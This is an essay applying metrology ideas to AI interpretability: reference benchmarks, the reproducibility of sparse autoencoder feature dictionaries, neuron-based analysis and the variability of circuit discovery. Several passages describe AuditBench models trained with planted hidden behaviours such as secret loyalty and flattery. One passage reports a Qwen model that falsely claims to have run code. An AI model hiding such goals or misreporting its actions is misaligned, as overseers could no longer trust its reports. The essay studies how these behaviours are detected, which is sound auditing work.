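Gupta and colleagues, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, defend their benchmarks as minimum tests, because a tool that fails under favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a large language model. But the reference may be at fault, as it was for Beckman's progesterone test and perhaps for the gradient-based tools on InterpBench. If a tool fails on several references that different teams prepared in different ways, a shared fault in the references is an unlikely explanation.

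On synthetic data, sparse autoencoders performed worse than simple probes. In AuditBench they helped little with any of the four types of model, although they did help the agent find one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. Szablewski and colleagues left autoencoders out of their main results because they produced so little valid signal, and Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit on natural behaviour. Each result has weaknesses, and autoencoders vary from one training run to the next, but together the results are strong evidence that current autoencoders add little to this kind of audit.

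It is harder to show that a method works, because all the reference models might be easy in the same way. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested their method on planted behaviours and then on a natural one. The method briefly trains a small share of a model's weights on examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting a model that already has the behaviour to learn it faster. It distinguished five of their own models from matched controls, then seven AuditBench models from the unmodified original. They then tested it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5 per cent of the trainable weights, the model reached 64 per cent of the score that full training produced for this behaviour, and 0 per cent for two behaviours it was not known to have. Kane and colleagues have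 not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit, but this sequence of tests is far more persuasive than any single benchmark.

### How the reference models score

Measured against the requirements for a certificate, the three main sets of references do well on everything except uncertainty and commutability.

| | InterpBench | SynthSAEBench | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | Identical files | Identical settings | Identical files |
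| Stability | Good | Good | Good for the files, but the AI agent and judge may change |
| Assigned value | A circuit | A list of features | A described behaviour |
| Uncertainty of that value | Not stated | None, since the features are exact | Not stated |
| Record of preparation | Public | Public | Public |
| Commutability | Checked with one tool on tiny networks | Similar rankings to language models | Results depend on how the behaviour was planted |

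The missing uncertainty matters most for AuditBench. Before using its models, Kane and colleagues tested 13 of the smaller versions, built on Qwen3-14B. They decided in advance that a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen model. Only 7 passed, and those that failed included the models for flattery, deference to users and secret loyalty to Russia. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 of their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the original model, but they used different prompts and a different judge. The assigned value evidently depends on who examines the model. A certificate could at least give the rate at which the behaviour appears, with its uncertainty. For a rate measured on 50 scenarios, as in AuditBench, the standard uncertainty is at most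 7 percentage points.

A certificate should also state what it does not cover. The one for ERM-DA634, a sister material of the blood described earlier, gives no certified value for nickel. Similarly, an AuditBench agent gets no credit for reporting quirks that Llama had before others were planted in it.

AuditBench also does not measure a false-alarm rate. All 56 of its models have a planted behaviour, and the agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Adding models without planted behaviours and letting the agent answer "nothing found" would be an easy improvement.

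*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) repeats AuditBench's two-stage training for four of the behaviours, starting from the documents, so the preparation record is good enough for others to use. But none of these studies had several laboratories measure the same models under common instructions, and the teams overlap. Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both InterpBench and SynthSAEBench, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic co-wrote both AuditBench and the study of unplanted behaviour. Blinding was also partial. AuditBench's agent was not told what to look for, but the researchers had tuned its tools on 12 of the 56 models. Szablewski and colleagues hid the quirk from the AI that interpreted the activation oracles and the steering, but they scored the logit lens by counting words already known to be relevant.

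## Shared feature dictionaries for open models

A reference model comes with a list of its contents because its makers built them in, but ordinary models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama have no such list. Several laboratories have trained and published feature dictionaries for these models, so anyone can study the same features. Laboratories could agree to use a public dictionary as a common standard for interpretability, as they once did with the platinum-iridium cylinder for mass. But a laboratory that trains its own dictionary on the same model will get a different list of features, and the differences can be large.

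### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns a list of activations, *x*, into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to produce *x̂*, an approximation of *x*. Researchers adjust both halves to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write it as

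*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λS*(*f*)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second term, *S* is a penalty for using features, often the sum of their strengths, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose an autoencoder could describe an activation with two features of total strength 3, leaving a squared error of 0.4, or with five features of total strength 5, leaving an error of 0.1. If *λ* is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.6, so the five-feature description has the lower loss. If *λ* is 0.2, the losses are 1.0 and 1.1, so the two-feature description does. A popular variant, the TopK autoencoder, has no penalty on total strength and keeps only the *k* largest strengths. Researchers therefore choose how sparse the description will be by setting *λ* or *k*. Neither term of the loss depends on what the model later does with the activation.

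The resulting dictionary also depends on the seed, the dictionary's size, and the sample of text. The seed is a number that fixes the random starting values. Training improves the autoencoder in small steps until no small step helps, so different starting points can lead to different stopping points. A larger dictionary may replace a general feature like "dog" with features for several breeds. The text matters because some features may always occur together in it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two such features. If every text in the sample that mentions Sherlock Holmes also mentions Watson, one feature may end up covering both.

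### What laboratories publish

Google DeepMind released the best-known collection, Gemma Scope, in 2024. Its more than 400 autoencoders cover every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and have over 30 million features in total. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, came out in December 2025 and covers the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Goodfire has published a dictionary for one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which the AuditBench team made its 56 test models. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) lists transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Lin and colleagues added a set for Qwen3-1.7B from the research group OpenMOSS in April 2026.

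Neuronpedia, a public website, gives each feature in many of these dictionaries an address made up of a model, a dictionary and a number. For example, according to its Neuronpedia entry, a small Gemini model labelled feature 39119 in Goodfire's dictionary for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B "clean and prepared processing". Although this label is vague, any laboratory can load that dictionary and use the address to look up exactly the same feature.

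However, each address is specific to one dictionary, even when two dictionaries describe the same model. In a dictionary of 24,576 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Neuronpedia shows a feature that makes the model more likely to write "clean" and, above all, "liness", as in "cleanliness". Neuronpedia has a smaller dictionary for the same layer, in which a feature with a different number also promotes "liness" most and suppresses "yip" most. These are almost certainly versions of one feature, but their scores for "liness" are 0.95 and 1.12. To combine results from the two dictionaries, a laboratory would need a table of matching features and a conversion factor for each pair.

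### How to match two dictionaries

Such a table starts from cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. In an invented example, dictionaries A and B have three features each.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.15. Swapping the partners of A2 and A3 would give 2.10.

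*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) counts a feature as shared if its similarity to its partner is at least 0.7. By that rule, A1 and A2 are shared and A3 is an "orphan", so the dictionaries share 67 per cent of their features. (The paper also requires the encoder's directions to give the same partner and pass the same threshold.) Song and colleagues report the average similarity of the pairs, which here is 2.15 / 3, or 0.72. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) lets several features have the same partner. A3 therefore counts as found, because its similarity to B2 is 0.75, and the score is 100 per cent.

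Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, find that with real dictionaries it makes little difference whether features are paired one-to-one or matched to their nearest partner. Whether the result is given as an average or as a share above a threshold makes a large difference, which is easy to overlook when two papers both report "consistency".

### How well separate runs agree

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. The two runs shared 42 per cent of their features. Across nine runs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For a much larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30 per cent.

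Some of the orphan features look meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its machine-written description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary fired on single characters inside longer words. A laboratory with only the second dictionary might never discover the first feature.

Song and colleagues think this picture is too pessimistic. They argue that interpretability researchers should make consistency a goal, because nobody can reuse a dictionary's labels, circuits or steering results if its features don't reappear in the next run. On the same small model, their TopK autoencoders reached an average similarity of 0.80 across three runs. They studied a different layer, used half as many features, and chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to a best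 case than a typical one. Because it is an average, many features could still be orphans.

Their theoretical argument has a similar gap, because it gives no assurance about a dictionary of realistic size. They adapt a theorem under which two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their features, if they explain the same data perfectly and no two sparse descriptions produce the same activation. The theorem uses a dataset of *k* × C(*d*, *k*)² examples, where *d* is the number of features, *k* is how many are active at once, and C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them. A toy dictionary of 16 features with 3 active needs 3 × 560², or 940,800, examples. For 16,384 features with 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits. Training can succeed with far fewer examples than the theorem uses, and the toy version came within 0.97 of the true features on 50,000.

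Gerasimov and colleagues have the most detailed data, from 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match.

| | Model | Features | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 2 | 42% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 2 | 30% shared |
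| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 16,384 | 3 | Average similarity 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 96 | Average chance of reappearing 0.75 |

Individual features varied widely around the last average. About 52 per cent reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. This method also gives each feature its own score with an uncertainty. A feature that reappears in 76 of 95 runs has an estimated probability of reappearing of 0.80, with a standard uncertainty of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 95), or about 0.04. Dictionary publishers could print the score and its uncertainty next to the feature's label.

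Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable features changed from run to run but together spanned much the same region of activation space each time, so the features that rarely reappear are not just noise. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same field with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. In an artificial dataset with 100 known features, the researchers put 20 of them in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but each of those 20 had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing.

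With longer training, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training text instead of the seed. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens recovered 2 per cent of the features in a reference dictionary trained on 500 million, and one trained on 50 million recovered 29 per cent. Yet the dictionaries trained on less text reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference.

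Common features are easier to reproduce than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' data, the matched features that fired least often had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those that fired most often. This is a problem for safety work, because a feature for a hidden aim that appears only in unusual circumstances would probably fire rarely, making it one of the features that two laboratories are least likely to share.

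The studies also disagree about which autoencoders to prefer. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the older type with a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Gerasimov and colleagues also found the older type more consistent, with fewer than 1 per cent of its features unstable, though it reconstructed the activations less accurately. The three teams used different models, settings and scores, any of which could explain the conflict. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, had the same difficulty comparing results across the 138 studies they surveyed.

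### Repeatability, so far

In metrological terms, nearly all of these experiments measure repeatability. One team trains several dictionaries with its own code, usually on the same text, and uses one run as the reference for another. To measure reproducibility, separate teams, such as Google DeepMind and Goodfire, would each need to train a dictionary for the same layer of the same model, using their own code and text. Blinding matters less here than in most comparisons because an algorithm does the matching, but someone still chooses the matching threshold and should do so before seeing the scores.

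Dictionaries that look independent can share a random seed. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every autoencoder in the original Gemma Scope. Another team found good agreement when it matched features between neighbouring layers of that collection, but some of that agreement may have come from the shared starting values.

Ghosh and colleagues also come close to Regnault's comparability test by measuring how well the best single feature in each dictionary detects a given concept. In one configuration, that feature was right 75.6 per cent of the time when the dictionary was trained on 5 million tokens and 80.5 per cent when it was trained on 500 million. But two detectors that are each right on 80 per cent of prompts can disagree with each other on as many as 40 per cent of them, so a proper comparability test would compare their answers prompt by prompt.

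### A random network as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software reported areas of the salmon's brain that responded to human emotions, because nobody had corrected for the many comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, since autoencoders, probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends treating each explanation as a statistical estimate, with an uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

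Gerasimov and colleagues ran this control on their own method by training autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed, but machine-written descriptions of the features could still score highly. This can happen because a random network passes on patterns already in the text, such as which word is present, and a feature can follow those patterns even if the network has learned nothing.

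Reappearance across seeds is therefore a better check than a convincing label, and it requires only computing time. Gerasimov and colleagues also used it to build a dictionary by pooling the features from many runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping those most likely to reappear, and briefly training the result. This dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. A dictionary made this way would be a stronger candidate for a public standard than one from any single run. It would still contain any mistake common to every run, just as the consensus value of the kilogram contains any error common to all the measurements behind it.

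### Naming a feature and finding one

A public feature dictionary can work like the grid in a street atlas. "Square C4" lets two people find the same street, although the grid lines don't exist on the ground. Similarly, if one laboratory reports that feature 39119 became stronger after a model's latest round of training, another laboratory can check that claim, even if the feature corresponds to nothing the model uses. Differences between dictionaries trained with different random seeds don't matter for this purpose, provided that everyone uses the same file.

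Most people want a dictionary to do more than identify features consistently. A regulator who hears that a model's "deception" feature stayed inactive during a test will assume that the model would have used that feature if it had deceived anyone. Neither a shared identifier nor the feature's stability across dictionaries supports this assumption. Two dictionaries might agree because both reflect a pattern in the text, or because both were built on the assumption that concepts are directions in the model's activation space.

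*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours when added to a model's activations at four different strengths. If a direction stood for one concept, increasing its strength should produce more of that concept. Two other vectors each steered the model well for one task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. These results show that a model can respond to one direction in several ways, although Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave strangely, so they don't show that ordinary dictionary features do the same. A laboratory should therefore test a feature at the strengths it reaches in normal use.

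### The model's own neurons

Some researchers propose doing without dictionaries. Neurons are part of the released model, so "neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct" refers to the same unit in every laboratory, and no interpretability researcher had to choose a seed, a dictionary size or a value of *λ*. Neurons are also trivial to match between a model and a retrained version of it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron before and after retraining to find which ones are responsible for a planted behaviour.

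Researchers moved away from neurons because most of them seemed unreadable. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted features from a one-layer model as an alternative, and in their interpretability ratings the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that the audits are preliminary and that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

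Other teams have measured narrower claims. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that descriptions using neurons can be as sparse as those using autoencoder features, which removes one of the main arguments for dictionaries. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a second model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

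In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), of Anthropic's fellows programme, examine what each neuron adds to the model's running calculation, not only what triggers it. They find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28, for example, fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of what triggers the neuron did not mention the name.

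This evidence comes from at least three groups, more than for most interpretability claims, but they measured different things in different models and have not yet reproduced one another's numbers. Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, with the same limit of 2.9 per cent on the rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest version to 21.5 per cent in the largest. Because the largest has so many more neurons, it still needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, so being able to read individual neurons would not be enough to make the model readable.

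Other specialists doubt the larger conclusion. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

Neurons are also limited as a common standard because their index numbers apply only to one model and its descendants, so they cannot connect a finding about Gemma to one about Llama. A second limit is that the things regulators care about may have no neuron of their own. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these mostly represent related concepts. In their second post, chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than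 a classifier trained on labelled examples. A laboratory that wants to report on deception would have to combine neurons, and two laboratories might choose different combinations.

Still, neurons would suit an inter-laboratory comparison better than dictionaries, because the organiser could skip the matching step. Two laboratories could each describe the same 500 neurons without seeing the other's work, and a third could test how well each description predicts the neurons' behaviour on new text. The organiser would have to say beforehand whether a description should cover what triggers a neuron or what it adds, since the two differ for the "John" neuron.

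## One circuit analysed thousands of ways

Researchers often explain how a model does something by naming a circuit, which is a list of components and the connections between them. A calibration certificate can state the uncertainty in a kilogram standard's mass in micrograms, but a numerical margin of error doesn't apply to a list. A laboratory could instead report how much of the circuit, and of the conclusion drawn from it, would change if another competent analyst made different reasonable choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this by analysing one small model in 15,840 ways.

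### How edge attribution finds a circuit

The model, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, which processes each word's activations separately. The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". A common measure of success, *M*, is the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Tom".

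An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another, and Mahale counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. To test one edge exactly, a researcher replaces its signal with the one from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names, and records how much *M* changes. Testing every edge on 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs, at two runs per edge for each prompt.

Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects for a prompt from three passes through the model. Two forward passes record the activations on each edge for the original and corrupted prompts. A backward pass gives the gradient, which is how much *M* would change for a small change in each activation. For an activation *a*,

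estimated effect = (*a* corrupted − *a* original) × ∂*M*/∂*a*

If an activation falls from 5 to 2 and the gradient is 0.1, the estimate is −0.3. The researcher adds up the estimates for all the activations on an edge, averages over the prompts, and keeps the edges with the largest results, whether positive or negative. These edges form the circuit. To check it, the researcher sends the corrupted signal through every other edge and sees how much of the original behaviour is left. (Despite the similar name, an attribution graph is a different product, which describes a single prompt.)

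### What happened when the settings changed

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". A circuit could help them do this, but Mahale argues that such documentation is useful only if a second analyst, using the same tool on the same system, would produce a compatible account.

Mahale took the options for seven analytic choices from published software and combined them. There were six ways to score edges, 22 combinations of how to corrupt a prompt and what to put in place of a removed signal, two wordings, five random seeds, four metrics for judging the circuit and three thresholds it had to reach. These multiply to 15,840 specifications. A seventh way to score edges crashed every time, and Mahale left it out instead of repairing the software under test. Mahale also published the plan before the main run and drafted an abstract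 for each possible outcome.

No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 specifications. The other 7,561 produced 3,218 different circuits. Mahale compared them in pairs using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, and the median was 0.04. Two 200-edge circuits with that overlap share about 15 edges, while two random sets of 200 edges would share about one.

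A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a claim that a provider might file. The claim gives the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1 per cent of the specifications that produced a circuit. The next most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5 per cent and contradicts the first, though both describe the same model doing the same task.

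The flip rate, *F*, is the probability that two different specifications lead to different claims. If *N* specifications produce claims, and *n* of them produce a particular claim, then

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

where the sum runs over the claims. Suppose five analysts reach the claims early, early, early, late and late. The sum is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, and *N*(*N* − 1) is 20, so *F* is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since six of the ten possible pairs disagree. In Mahale's data *F* was 0.732, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.725 to 0.738. Nine equally common claims would give about 0.889. The narrow interval covers only this set of specifications and makes no allowance for other models or tasks.

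Mahale proposes that a claim should be filed only if nearly all reasonable analyses reach it. Even the loosest version of the rule requires 80 per cent of analyses to agree, about twice the share that reached the most common claim.

### How much of the disagreement is about size

Much of the contradiction is between very large and very small circuits. All 2,692 specifications that kept 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim, almost certainly the "early layers, distributed" one. Another 2,492 kept only ten edges. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell from 73.2 to 27.5 per cent.

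That lower figure somewhat overstates agreement, because the largest circuits include so many components that the rule can hardly produce a second claim. At each size from 10 to 2,000 edges, the flip rate was between 34 and 58 per cent. Still, holding size constant reduced disagreement more than fixing any of the seven choices. In this study the other settings determined circuit size, but laboratories could agree on a number of edges beforehand.

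Size also distorts the comparison with chance. Mahale drew random sets of edges, matched in size to the real circuits, and applied the same rule to them. Across all sizes, the random sets had a flip rate of 67.7 per cent, which made them look more consistent than the real circuits. But a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every component and always leads to the same claim. When size was held fixed, the real circuits had the lower flip rate, 27.5 per cent against 42.3 per cent for the random sets, so circuit discovery does find something about the model.

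The study does unusually well on uncertainty but poorly on the other four of the five questions for an interpretability result. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the study cannot show which specifications were right. One author ran every analysis with one software library on one model and one task. Preregistration gave some of the protection of blinding, but Mahale also chose the rule that turns circuits into claims. Changing the rule's size categories kept the flip rate between 0.70 and 0.77, while leaving size out of the claim lowered it to 0.57. The threshold discarded specifications unevenly, so one metric supplied 52 per cent of those that remained instead of the planned 25. Mahale has preregistered a replication on another model, Pythia-160M.

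### Variation within and between laboratories

Metrologists split the scatter in an inter-laboratory comparison into two parts. They write each result as

*x* = *m* + *B* + *e*

where *m* is the overall mean, *B* is a shift that affects everything one laboratory measures, and *e* is the error of a single measurement. If the shifts have variance *σ*²between and the errors *σ*²within, results from different laboratories have variance

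*σ*²total = *σ*²between + *σ*²within

Suppose three laboratories each measure the lead in the same water twice, in micrograms per litre. The first gets 9.9 and 10.1, the second 11.9 and 12.1, and the third 13.9 and 14.1. The standard deviation within each laboratory is about 0.14, but the total standard deviation is about 2.0 because the laboratories differ from one another. Averaging a hundred measurements in one laboratory would reduce only the variation within that laboratory. Variation between laboratories that the stated uncertainties do not account for is called dark uncertainty, and it also appears in measurements of the gravitational constant.

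A claim such as "early layers" has no variance, but the flip rate can be used instead of variance. Changing the random seed, which here picks the prompts, is like repeating a measurement in the same laboratory. The other choices are like the habits that differ between laboratories. The table shows how much the flip rate falls when all analysts agree on one choice and the other choices vary.

| Choice that analysts agree on | Options | Flip rate | Reduction |
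|---|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 0.5939 | 0.1377 |
| Signal that replaces a removed one | 7 | 0.7014 | 0.0302 |
| Way to score edges | 6 | 0.7018 | 0.0298 |
| Threshold | 3 | 0.7070 | 0.0246 |
| Way to corrupt the prompt | 4 | 0.7092 | 0.0224 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 0.7232 | 0.0084 |
| Random seed | 5 | 0.7307 | 0.0009 |

Agreeing on the metric reduces disagreement about 150 times as much as agreeing on the seed. So a laboratory that got the same claim from five seeds would have learned very little about what a laboratory using another metric would report. The seven reductions add up to only 0.25 because much of the disagreement depends on combinations of choices.

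Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, suggest deciding before the analysis whether to average over these choices or report them separately. They average over interchangeable settings that the published result will not name, such as seeds, and report each version separately when the result will name the setting. On one set of science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no examples and lost by 16.6 when it contained two. The average puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. By the same reasoning, a laboratory should average circuit scores over seeds but report one circuit per metric.

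Mahale's "laboratories" were combinations of settings, but neuroscientists have done the experiment with real teams. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues had 70 teams use the same brain scans to test nine hypotheses about which regions were active. No two teams chose the same workflow. On average, 20 per cent of the teams disagreed with the majority on a hypothesis, where the maximum possible is 50 per cent. This corresponds to a flip rate of about 0.32, compared with 0.395 for Mahale's simplest claim, which had only two possible versions.

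Teams whose statistical maps of the brain were highly correlated still reached different verdicts, partly because each team had to turn a continuous map into a yes-or-no answer. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend in *Go Figure* that researchers show weaker results too, faded according to their strength, instead of hiding everything below a cut-off. They note that doing so reveals more agreement among the 70 teams than people had appreciated. Interpretability laboratories could likewise publish the scores of all 32,491 edges, so others can see whether two circuits differ in substance or only in a few edges near the cut-off.

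### Noise and multiple right answers

Some of the variation between circuits is noise that better methods could reduce. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the effects of edges in GPT-2 small exactly. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They also resampled each dataset's prompts with replacement 100 times and found a new circuit each time. The average Jaccard index over three models and three tasks was 0.561, so two circuits of 100 edges would share about 72.

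Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of this noise to a popular refinement of edge attribution. The refinement moves from the corrupted prompt to the original in steps and averages the gradients, weighting each step equally. Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and rises to 4 in the second, where the gradient is 0.1. Equal weighting gives 4 × 0.55 = 2.2. Wu and colleagues instead weight each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step, which gives 0 × 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Across samples of prompts, their circuits overlapped about as much as those from the older method, and often more.

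But better estimates did not remove the effect of wording. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates for subject–verb agreement whose circuits shared almost no edges. If the model really handles the two groups differently, "the circuit for subject–verb agreement" is underspecified, as "the temperature of boiling water" was before anyone specified the vessel and the pressure. Méloux and colleagues found a much higher overlap of 0.799 between paraphrased datasets, and wording mattered little in Mahale's study. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt, whereas the others averaged over many prompts.

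Even unlimited data would not solve a harder problem, which is that the field's own criteria may not pick out a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each of these had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations.

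Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability because the evidence cannot single out one answer. It was worse in larger networks and milder in networks trained on several tasks at once. These networks are far simpler than a language model, but Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should explain why. They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions.

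Different circuits may likewise be equivalent descriptions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with prompts of random words in which the model has to continue a sequence it has already seen. They varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but the edges that seemed specific to one frequency group also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. As a positive control, they trained small networks to follow two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

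This is good evidence that different lists of edges can describe the same mechanism. It also shows that laboratories must specify how they test a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by 85 percentage points.

Mahale argues that this defence fails for the GPT-2 circuits, because they do not succeed on the same prompts. Two circuits that are each right on 70 per cent of prompts will agree on 58 per cent by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond that level, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015.

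The figure is less damaging than it looks. At one end of the range of sizes, average accuracy was only 51 per cent, about the same as guessing between two names, and circuits that cannot do the task have no shared mechanism to reveal. At the other end, average accuracy was 95 per cent and two circuits agreed on 92 per cent of prompts, so a low kappa there mainly means that their few errors fell on different prompts.

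Results also depend on the method used to find the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and checks the effect. In their larger models, ACDC's circuits recovered 79 to 99 per cent of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size found by a form of edge attribution recovered 2 to 15 per cent. Mahale tested only the edge attribution family. The two studies are compatible if circuits found by one good method are interchangeable, but circuits found with a range of settings, some of them poor, are not. Laboratories could test this directly by exchanging circuits and running each one on the others' prompts.

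### When a known case fails the test

A range of settings matters less if analysts can tell which ones work. Mahale used random edge sets as a negative control, a case where the method should find nothing. The study had no positive control, in which the method is tested on a circuit already known to exist. Running the same specifications on InterpBench's networks, whose makers assigned the circuits, would show which settings recover them.

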